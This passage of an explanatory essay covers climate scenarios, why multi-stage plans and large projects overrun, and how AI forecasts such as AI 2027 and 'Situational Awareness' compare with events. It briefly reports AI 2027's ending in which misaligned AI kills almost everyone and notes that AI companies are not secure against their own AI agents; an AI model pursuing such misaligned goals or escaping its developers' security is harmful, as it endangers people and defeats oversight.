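| Low-to-Negative | 1.7°C | 2,360 |
| Low | 1.8°C | 1,360 |
| Medium-to-Low | 2.3°C | 1,450 |
| High-to-Low | 2.8°C | 1,480 |

The Very Low and Low-to-Negative scenarios end the century at almost the same temperature, but Low-to-Negative starts rapid emissions cuts later and needs 3.6 times as much carbon removal. The delay explains only part of this difference, because different teams produced the two scenarios with different models.

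In the Low-to-Negative scenario, machines that filter the air remove about 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2100. In the early 2020s, people removed about 2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it with forests. All newer methods combined accounted for roughly 1 million tonnes. Removal by these methods would have to grow by about 13% a year for more than 75 years to reach 16 billion tonnes. Solar power grew faster over the past decade, but carbon removal, like green hydrogen, mostly needs a government to pay for it.

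Storage capacity may be another limit. In the Low-to-Negative scenario, about 1,750 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide are stored underground by 2150. One recent estimate puts the prudent limit at 1,460 billion tonnes, with a range of 1,290 to 2,710 billion.

Supporters of these pathways can point out that governments asked for them and that their removal figures show the consequences of delay. But the pathways also allow a government to say after every missed deadline that 1.5°C is still achievable, because modellers can always offset the excess emissions by assuming enough carbon removal in the 2080s.

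### Whether a scenario without a probability can be wrong

A scenario isn't wrong just because emissions took another path, but a set of scenarios can fail if emissions fall outside its range, as happened with the 1990 set. A scenario can also be internally inconsistent. Burgess and colleagues point out that in SSP5-8.5, today's developing regions are richer in 2100 than rich countries are now, while some studies project that this much warming would make many of those regions uninhabitable. Van Vuuren and colleagues still deliberately leave climate damage out of the new scenarios so that researchers who estimate damage don't count it twice. Every new scenario therefore assumes that climate change does no harm, which is least plausible in the High scenario.

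Calling a scenario plausible is a weak claim about its probability. The claim is hard to grade because "not negligible" could mean 10% or 0.1%, and because a path can be plausible in 2011 and implausible in 2026 without anyone having made a mistake. Modellers decline to assign probabilities, which honestly reflects how little they agree on, but this leaves users, who usually know less, to judge the probabilities themselves. An engineer choosing the height of a sea wall can't build for five scenarios at once, and picking one treats it as a forecast even if the modellers didn't intend it as one.

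*High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, published in 2024, compares the SSP scenarios with probabilistic projections from the research institute Resources for the Future. In those projections, the chance that emissions in 2100 will exceed those in SSP5-8.5, the highest scenario, is well below 1%. Emissions have at least a 95% chance of being above those in SSP1-1.9, the lowest scenario, throughout the century. A study that ran only these two scenarios would therefore have covered only futures that are very unlikely under these projections. The probabilities rest on subjective judgements, but people can score them against actual emissions as the years pass.

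Of the seven new scenarios, Medium is the one people are most likely to mistake for a forecast next. It is the only one in which today's policies simply continue, so people who want to know where the world is heading will probably quote its 2.9°C of warming. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn that it is not a "most likely" scenario, and Hausfather expects governments to keep strengthening their policies.

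## Why plans with many stages slip

A roadmap can have a reasonable date for every stage and still have little chance of staying on schedule. Part of the reason is arithmetic, which would apply even if every planner were honest and well informed. The rest comes from how people judge stories and plan large projects.

### Small risks in sequence and in parallel

Suppose a roadmap has six stages, each with an 80% chance of finishing on time if the earlier ones did. The chance that all six finish on time is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Someone who reviews the stages one at a time may find nothing wrong, because each is four times as likely to finish on time as to finish late.

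A single stage has the same problem if it needs several things at once. If a factory can't open without ten separate inputs, and each has a 90% chance of being ready on time, all ten will be ready only about 35% of the time.

Early inputs don't compensate for late ones. Suppose a factory needs ten inputs before it can open, and each is equally likely to arrive a month early or a month late. The inputs are on time on average, but the factory opens a month late unless all ten are early, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Project schedulers call this effect merge bias, and it makes a plan run late even when nobody has been optimistic about any single part.

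The odds improve if stages tend to succeed together. Completing the first stage suggests that the team is competent and its funding secure, so the next stage may be more likely to succeed than it looked at the start. If the first of the six stages has an 80% chance, and each later one has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing all six rises from 26% to 47%. Likewise, ten inputs from a single supplier might all be on time or all be late, and the factory would then have a 90% chance of opening on time. Stages can also hinder each other, as when the targets of the first Soviet five-year plan competed for the same resources.

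Spare time in the schedule also helps plans with many stages stay on time. The 1994 semiconductor roadmap left about a year of slack per generation of chips, which helps explain why its feature sizes never arrived late, even though each generation needed new printing machines, materials and packaging at the same time.

A delay passes from one task to the next only if it is longer than the spare time between them. *Activity networks determine project performance* (2022) found that in construction projects where each late task made fewer than one other task late on average, delays died out and under 1% of tasks were late. Above that threshold, the share reached 15% in the worst cases. The critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks and the one project managers usually watch, did not explain how delays spread. *Local network growth* (2026) describes the 2022 paper's data as 77 projects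 worth more than $10 billion, with plans of up to about 16,000 tasks. In a separate sample of 14 engineering projects, *Uncovering the fragility of large-scale engineering project networks* (Santolini, Ellinas and Nicolaides, 2020) found that the projects that performed badly had their largest disruptions in tasks that many others depended on.

### Why detail is persuasive

Adding a detail to a forecast can never make it more probable. An invasion followed by a diplomatic crisis is only one way a diplomatic crisis could happen, so it can't be more likely than a diplomatic crisis from any cause. People often judge it more likely anyway, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

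Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The geometric mean of their answers was 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations, and their mean was more than three times as high, at 0.47%. The forecasters also gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, but 0.36% to the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

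Each forecaster saw only one version of a question. The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that nobody could therefore have taken the shorter version to mean a suspension without an invasion.

The extra detail makes the scenario seem more likely because it supplies a cause. A break in relations seems quite likely if the Soviet Union has just invaded Poland. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from that conditional probability and don't lower it enough to account for the chance that there is no invasion. They also argue that thinking in scenarios biases people towards expecting success, because a plan succeeds through a series of likely steps, which are easy to picture, but can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely.

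The experiments don't show how common the error is, because Tversky and Kahneman designed their questions to produce it. They also found that asking for counts instead of percentages made the error less common. When they asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. That fell to 25% when they asked for the number of men out of 100, and to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. Readers can use counts for a roadmap too, by imagining 100 attempts at the six-stage plan and counting how many are still on time after each stage: 80, 64, 51, 41, 33 and 26.

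### The record of large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, of Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has the largest collection of data on project overruns. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the inflation-adjusted final cost of 11,011 projects in 126 countries with the estimate at the final decision to invest. The table shows nine of the paper's 23 project types.

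| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 39% | 27% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 75% | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 233% | 52% |

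Only about half of the 11,011 projects went over budget, so a minority with very large overruns accounts for much of the averages. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) found the same pattern in an earlier sample of 1,471 IT projects. The average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six went over budget by 200% on average and took almost 70% longer than planned. The other five-sixths must therefore have come in slightly under budget on average.

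Evidence on delays is more limited. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, cite average time overruns of 23% for transport projects, 45% for dams and 74% for hydroelectric power. With a 45% overrun, a dam scheduled to take eight years would open more than three and a half years late. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Overspend?*, found that the typical public-sector IT project stayed within budget but took 24% longer than expected. For the Olympics, by contrast, the opening date can't move, so problems raise the cost instead.

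Projects meet several goals at once much less often than they meet one. In Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023), Flyvbjerg's co-author says that just under half of projects come in on budget, 8.5% on budget and on time, and 0.5% on budget, on time and with the promised benefits. So fewer than one in five of the projects that met their budget also met their deadline, though a project that opens even a day late counts as missing it. According to *A Hetero-functional Graph Theory Perspective of Engineering Management of Mega-Projects* (2025), Flyvbjerg had also estimated that very large projects have a one in a thousand chance of meeting all three goals, by multiplying three chances of one in ten. That calculation treats the three goals as independent, which is unlikely within a single project under one management.

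### Why projects overrun, and how good the data are

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate the cost, time and risks of their own plans and overestimate the benefits. Planners take an inside view, thinking through the parts of their own project, rather than an outside view, which would mean looking at how similar projects turned out. Flyvbjerg adds that promoters deliberately give low figures to win approval.

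Overruns can also occur without optimism or dishonesty. Suppose two rail lines would each cost $100 million, and honest engineers estimate one at $80 million and the other at $120 million. A government that picks the line with the lower estimate will overrun by 25%, although the estimates were right on average. A similar selection may affect roadmaps if those with earlier target dates attract more funding.

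The engineering researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui blame cost overruns on complexity and ordinary error more than on bias. They also want to measure overruns from the signed contract, which gives smaller figures. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) reply in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that the decision to build is the right starting point for judging whether decision-makers had good information. The earlier starting point is more relevant to roadmaps, which planners usually publish long before anyone signs a contract.

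Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that their original sample of transport projects was not representative. They think it understates overruns, because well-run organisations are more likely to keep good records and share them. But the newer data come partly from auditors' reports, and auditors often investigate projects because something has gone wrong. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, since many owners released their figures only under non-disclosure agreements.

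Independent studies give mixed support. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* reports that more than 75% of a separate set of 401 electricity projects went over budget. Chapman found that Swedish road and rail projects typically exceeded their budgets by only about 2.7%. Large overruns are therefore not inevitable, at least for familiar kinds of project in a well-run system.

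The main argument of the 2026 paper by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, that building from repeated standard units reduces overruns, is weaker than the data in its table. They report an average overrun of 12% for projects built this way and 54% for all others. However, the four project types they classify as standard are the four with the lowest overruns in their ranking, so the comparison was bound to favour them. IT projects make up more than half of the other group, and without them its average falls to about 33%. The explanation is still plausible and fits the contrast between solar panels and reactors, but this comparison is a poor test of it.

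### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting is a way to make planners take the outside view. It has three steps:

1. Find a class of finished projects that resemble the new one.
2. Work out how far their results differed from their estimates, including the spread as well as the average.
3. Place the new project in that distribution and adjust its estimate to match the risk its funders will accept.

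By Flyvbjerg's figures, planners would need to raise a rail project's cost estimate by 40% to have an even chance of staying within budget, and by 68% to have a 90% chance. A line that engineers estimate at $1 billion would therefore get a budget of $1.4 billion or $1.68 billion. Planners first used the method on Edinburgh's proposed Tram Line 2, according to *From Nobel Prize to project management*.

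Britain made the method compulsory for large government projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 transport projects approved after that date with 50 large public projects from an earlier government review. The average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. The British budgets were meant to have a 50% chance of being enough, and 62% of the projects stayed within them. In the United States, where planners did not use the method, budgets were meant to have a 70% chance of being enough, but only 53% of 68 projects stayed within them.

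The fall from 38% to 5% is encouraging but probably exaggerates the benefit. The earlier review covered public projects in general, while 35 of the 39 later ones were roads, which overrun by only about 15% on average in Flyvbjerg's data. A more generous budget is also easier to stay within, so fewer overruns don't prove that the projects cost less. Individual results still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over.

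Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on reference class forecasting and found generally positive but mixed results. One study of 57 hydroelectric projects financed by the World Bank concluded that the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) describes a Danish railway signalling programme that used the method to set its budget of 23.6 billion kroner and still ran into trouble. Promoters can also game the method by lowering their first estimate, since they know someone will raise it.

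The hardest step is choosing the reference class. A broad class, such as all IT projects, mixes very different risks, while a narrow one may contain only a few cases. New technologies have no past projects to form a class. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) calls the lack of any past fusion plants the central difficulty in applying the method to fusion, so analysts have to use data from other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Those data are still evidence, but the choice of projects can determine the forecast.

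### The case for detailed scenarios

A scenario such as AI 2027, which narrates the development of AI in dated steps, is easy to criticise with the conjunction argument, which says that many details are unlikely to all come true. Defenders usually reply that nobody claims every detail will occur. If a scenario contains 20 independent details, each with a 70% chance, the chance that all 20 come true is less than 1 in 1,000, but about 14 of them should. It makes more sense to score the details separately than to declare the whole scenario wrong at the first miss.

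Detail also makes errors easier to find, such as the clash between clock speed and power in the 2001 semiconductor roadmap, which a forecast of "much faster computers" would have hidden. Tversky and Kahneman note that a forecast of 6 to 9% inflation can be more useful than one of 3 to 12%, although it is less likely to be right. They accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they call them highly misleading as the main way to judge probabilities.

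This defence covers people who use a scenario to rehearse decisions, look for contradictions or collect claims to check later. It doesn't cover readers who become more confident in the outcome because the story leading to it is convincing, or authors who count the details that came true as successful predictions and dismiss the rest as illustration.

Critics can also misuse the arithmetic, because a low probability for one route doesn't make the outcome unlikely when other routes may lead to it. If ten mutually exclusive routes to an outcome each have a 5% chance, the outcome has a 50% chance. The argument is stronger against a scenario's dates. If an author gives each stage its most likely duration and leaves no slack, the final date will probably be too early, unless the author has underestimated the underlying pace, as happened with solar power.

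## AI scenarios and milestones checked against events

Three detailed AI scenarios are now old enough to check in part, though their best-known claims concern 2027 and later. Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, before he worked at OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024, shortly after leaving OpenAI. Kokotajlo and four co-authors published "AI 2027" in April 2025. Much of what the scenarios predicted about the technology has happened, sometimes later than expected, but their predictions about politics have been less accurate.

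### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo wrote the essay one year at a time, asking what would plausibly follow from the year before. He goes through the results with Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk, in the magazine's interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). The table shows the main predictions they discussed.

| Year | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Training a top model costs over $100 million, and revenue covers it | Correct |
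| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chip restrictions | Correct, but in 2022 |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases, and nobody trains much bigger models | Wrong |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda grows enormously, and political groups split into separate internets | Wrong, or much weaker than predicted |
| 2025 | Developers stop chasing size and let models work for longer before they answer | Largely correct |
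| 2025 | Companies train AI agents on games such as Diplomacy | Agents came, but from training on maths, coding and web research |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | Exceeded |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally become useful | Correct, in Kokotajlo's view |

Collier called the predictions "frighteningly accurate". That is fair for the technical predictions, especially since the essay came out more than a year before ChatGPT. Someone who extended the growth in training costs would have predicted the $100 million model, but probably not the chip restrictions or the switch from bigger models to longer reasoning. Kokotajlo thinks he was lucky to get so many of the exact years right.

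His forecasts missed in two ways. He expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did, the usual error with large construction projects. He also expected governments and political parties to use AI for persuasion much more than they seem to have done. He now has "huge error bars" on the persuasion forecast, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

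Two people who knew the outcomes graded the text informally, reading it together without a scoring rule, and some of the hits depend on interpretation. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote about "bureaucracies" of models, meaning several copies that call on one another and check one another's work. Today's AI agents are easy to recognise in that description, but a grader in 2021 couldn't have said exactly what would count. One numerical prediction was that a post written mostly by AI would score over 100 points on the forum LessWrong in 2025, but neither grader could remember such a post.

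### "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner's argument was mostly extrapolation. He estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms were contributing a similar gain, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold a year. He expected a total gain of between a thousandfold and a millionfold from GPT-4's release in 2023 to the end of 2027, with 100,000-fold as his best guess. He compared this to the jump from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4. He concluded it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

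His investment forecasts have been good. He expected global AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026. At the start of that year, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $650 billion of capital spending, most of it for AI. He also expected one-gigawatt data centres in 2026, and companies were opening sites of about that size.

Revenue has grown quickly too, but probably not as quickly as he thought. By naively extending OpenAI's growth, he projected that a company like Google or Microsoft would earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion and Anthropic's was about $9 billion. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that revenue at the leading companies, excluding Google, was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Half a year at that rate would take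 OpenAI and Anthropic together to about $80 billion. Google and Microsoft don't separate their AI revenue clearly enough for anyone to check his projection against it.

The forecast for training runs is the most doubtful. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, guessed that no company had yet trained a model with substantially more computing power than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. On Aschenbrenner's trend, the computing power used in the largest run should have roughly tripled in that time. Companies keep these figures secret, so the guess could easily be wrong. If it is right, AI improved rapidly in 2025 without substantially larger training runs, one of the inputs that Aschenbrenner treated as essential.

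Aschenbrenner attached hardly any probabilities to his claims, so nobody can test his calibration. "Strikingly plausible" might mean 30% or 70%. He predicted that models would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. They did so on exam questions well before then, but whether they can do so over a week of office work is still arguable.

### What AI 2027 claimed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its own models to speed up AI research. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, AI agents in the scenario improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace. AI passes human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence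 by early 2028. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the companies keep racing and misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, they slow down and survive.

The scenario's website gives "predictive accuracy" as the goal, so it seems fair to score it as a forecast. But Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 saying that 2027 was their modal (most likely) year and that their medians were later. A mode and a median can differ a lot. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and spreads the rest over the next few decades, 2027 is the mode even though the event probably won't happen that year.

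In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Lifland explains how the gap arose. When the team began writing in early 2024, the story's dates matched Kokotajlo's median. His median had moved later by the time they published, but they kept the original dates because moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work.

Lifland also describes a problem with building a story from the most likely event at each step. If something dramatic has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome for any given month is that nothing dramatic happens, yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is 52%. A story made only of likely months would be too calm, and the scenario therefore includes details its authors thought improbable. Lifland recalls giving perhaps 10 or 20% to the particular goals the AI ends up with.

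### The pace multiplier

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks whether events are moving more slowly or quickly than in the group's own AI 2027 scenario. It scores 15 quantitative predictions with a pace multiplier, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so progress ran at roughly a third of the predicted pace. Progress fell further behind the prediction on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test in which models fix real software bugs. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. That is a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about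 0.2 times the predicted pace on the simplest calculation.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project combined the predictions and estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. The result depends on the method of averaging. Averaging across categories such as revenue and computing power gave between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The project preferred the lower figure because it thought computing power alone was weak evidence of what models could do.

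They turn a pace into a date by dividing the scenario's time by the multiplier. An event that AI 2027 puts 24 months after publication, in April 2027, would take 24 / 0.65 = 37 months and arrive in May 2028. The scenario's progress from full coding automation to superintelligence, which takes up 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allow for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moves that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

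A pace of 65% is between the average paces implied by two of the authors' own forecasts. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, where AGI means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The scenario reaches AGI in late 2027, about 2.6 years after publication. Counting to the middle of each median year, Kokotajlo expected AGI to take 3.2 years and Lifland 6.2, which correspond to average paces of about 80% and 40% of the scenario's.

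Later estimates of the pace were higher. The group put it at about 75% in July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90%, depending on the measures and averaging method. At 75%, the 24 months of progress would take 32 months, and at 90% it would take about 27.

Part of that rise may come from changes in method. For the August reading, the authors dropped expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been especially slow. They also began to estimate the effect of AI on research separately for public and internal models. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but removing a very low score raises the average even if progress hasn't sped up. The readings of 65%, 75% and 70 to 90% therefore don't form a reliable trend.

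### Where AI 2027 was right and wrong

The table covers both gradings, with the authors' own judgement where no public figure exists.

| Subject | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Computing power, late 2025 | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
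| Leading company's lead over its rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China's gap behind the best American models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months |
| China merges its AI companies' research, mid-2026 | Begins | No sign of it |
| Security at the leading company, mid-2026 | Safe from major criminal groups and insiders | Not reached |

Revenue is the clearest success, and other forecasters predicted it much less accurately. Respondents to a public survey about AI in 2025 follow the field closely, but they underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. They also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark, predicting a best score of 88% by the end of the year when the actual best was 81%.

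The scenario was weakest on politics. In its chapter for mid-2026, titled "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government begins to nationalise AI research. Lifland and colleagues concede that this has not happened. They also doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic deserve the security rating that the scenario gave its leading company, because neither is secure against its own AI agents. Their largest error was in predicting public attention to AI, though they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it.

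Many of the qualitative predictions for 2025 were correct but easy to make. AI 2027 predicted agents that would impress in demonstrations but bungle real tasks, which described 2025 well. It also described companies training models to follow a written specification, which the authors admit was already true when they published. A commenter on the grading post also pointed out that the authors graded the gap between the leading company and its rivals without naming the company they thought was leading.

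#### The error in the graph

The most technical prediction concerned METR's time horizon measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds a given share of the time. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour completes four out of five tasks that take a person an hour.

The AI 2027 team shared a graph alongside the scenario predicting how time horizons would grow. In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal showed that the curve did not match the team's own model, and the team agreed. Actual time horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which AI masters coding by March 2027. The forecast was almost exactly right by the second measure, but readers had seen only the incorrect curve.

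*METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, estimates that the length of tasks recent models can complete doubles about every 3.5 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year, compared with doubling every seven months in METR's original trend. METR may not be able to track this growth for much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

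### The acceleration of late 2026

AI 2027's main claim is that AI will speed up AI research, and for most of the period this was among the hardest parts of the scenario to measure. AI 2027 predicted that AI would make software research 50% faster in early 2026 and 90% faster by the end of the year. But METR's first controlled experiment, in early 2025, found that experienced programmers took longer to complete tasks with AI tools than without them. In a later survey, however, Anthropic's employees reported that AI had doubled their coding speed. Lifland and colleagues lowered their own estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, so progress on this measure looked well behind the scenario's schedule as late as August 2026.

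In November METR published much stronger evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff had access to internal company data for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's score on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI assistance caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

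If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI adds about 0.7, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, arrived at the same 1.7 and calculated that it was about five months ahead of AI 2027. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

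"Five months ahead" refers only to how much AI is speeding up AI development, not to revenue, security or Chinese policy. The same measure went from well behind schedule to well ahead in three months, which seems odd. AI may have become much more useful to researchers during 2026, but the estimates before METR's visit were mostly surveys and guesses, so much of the jump could come from correcting them.

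The new estimate has weaknesses too. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. At 1.4, the same arithmetic gives an AI speed-up of only about 1.3, and the five-month lead would probably disappear. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

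Some of the acceleration began before AI could have caused much of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that three of its four measures of capability had sped up since 2023. Models trained to reason step by step, a new method that people invented, were improving two to three times as fast as other models. METR likewise thinks that causes other than AI assistance played a larger part in late 2025.

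The finding surprised well-informed people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5 times when it released a model six weeks earlier. He adds that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump.

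### How the authors changed their minds

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. The last row uses the April 2026 update, which moved both dates forward by about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
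| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Between the end of 2022 and January 2026, just over three years, Kokotajlo pushed back his estimated date for AGI by about three and a half years, so by his own estimate AGI was getting no closer. Neither he nor Lifland had ever been confident of 2027, so it was unfair of several newspapers to report the change as a retreat from a confident prediction, although the year in the scenario's title invites that reading.

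The biggest single change came from a new model more than from events. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that in December 2025 the new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, mainly because it assumed AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Eleven months later, METR's estimate contradicted that assumption. The older, cruder model had been closer on this point, but it isn't yet clear which model gave the better date.

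Forecast timelines then shortened quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It cites faster growth in time horizons and the sudden popularity of coding agents. By November, all the forecasters in the new update expected an AI in 2027 that could replace every human researcher at an AI company, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

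Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the automated researcher will arrive, and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's figures about its own staff. If Anthropic is unusual, or if its employees overrate their tools, several of the methods will be wrong for the same reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

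The forecast dates moved several years later and then several years earlier within twenty months, so anyone planning around the latest one should expect it to move again. Large revisions aren't a fault in themselves, since a forecaster who ignored new evidence would be worse.

### Panels and surveys that expected less

Most groups that forecast AI progress underestimated its speed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked separate panels of AI experts and forecasters with strong records on short-term questions how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave it an average chance of 8.6% and the forecasters 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

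The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly polls several hundred specialists. It also expected slower progress than occurred on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and on the length of tasks that models could complete in METR's tests. These misses are more informative than the one on the Olympiad because language models were already improving rapidly when the panel made its forecasts, and the panellists apparently expected that improvement to slow.

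Researchers responding to surveys have predicted even slower progress. In December 2024 the median respondent in one survey expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics in about 2054. AI systems did so in 2026, about 28 years early. An error that large is hard to attribute to wording, but wording does affect the answers in these surveys. The AI Futures Project points out that in a 2023 survey of AI academics the median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Researchers gave the later date when asked about automating every occupation instead of every task. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the respondents probably hadn't thought about either date for long.

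The errors ran in both directions, and forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Epoch AI, which reviewed forecasts for 2025, argues that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much because of those overestimates. It also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Benchmark results are only a partial test of the two views, because someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that they are weak evidence of how well AI does real work.

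The detailed scenarios were more accurate than these groups' forecasts. This is some evidence of skill, because the surveys show what informed people believed at the time, a better baseline than exists for most old technology forecasts. But we would also expect this result if their writers were just more optimistic about the technology than everyone else during years when optimism happened to be right.

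### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two internal goals: an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might completely fail to meet these roadmap targets. OpenAI controls both the work and most of the evidence about whether it succeeds.

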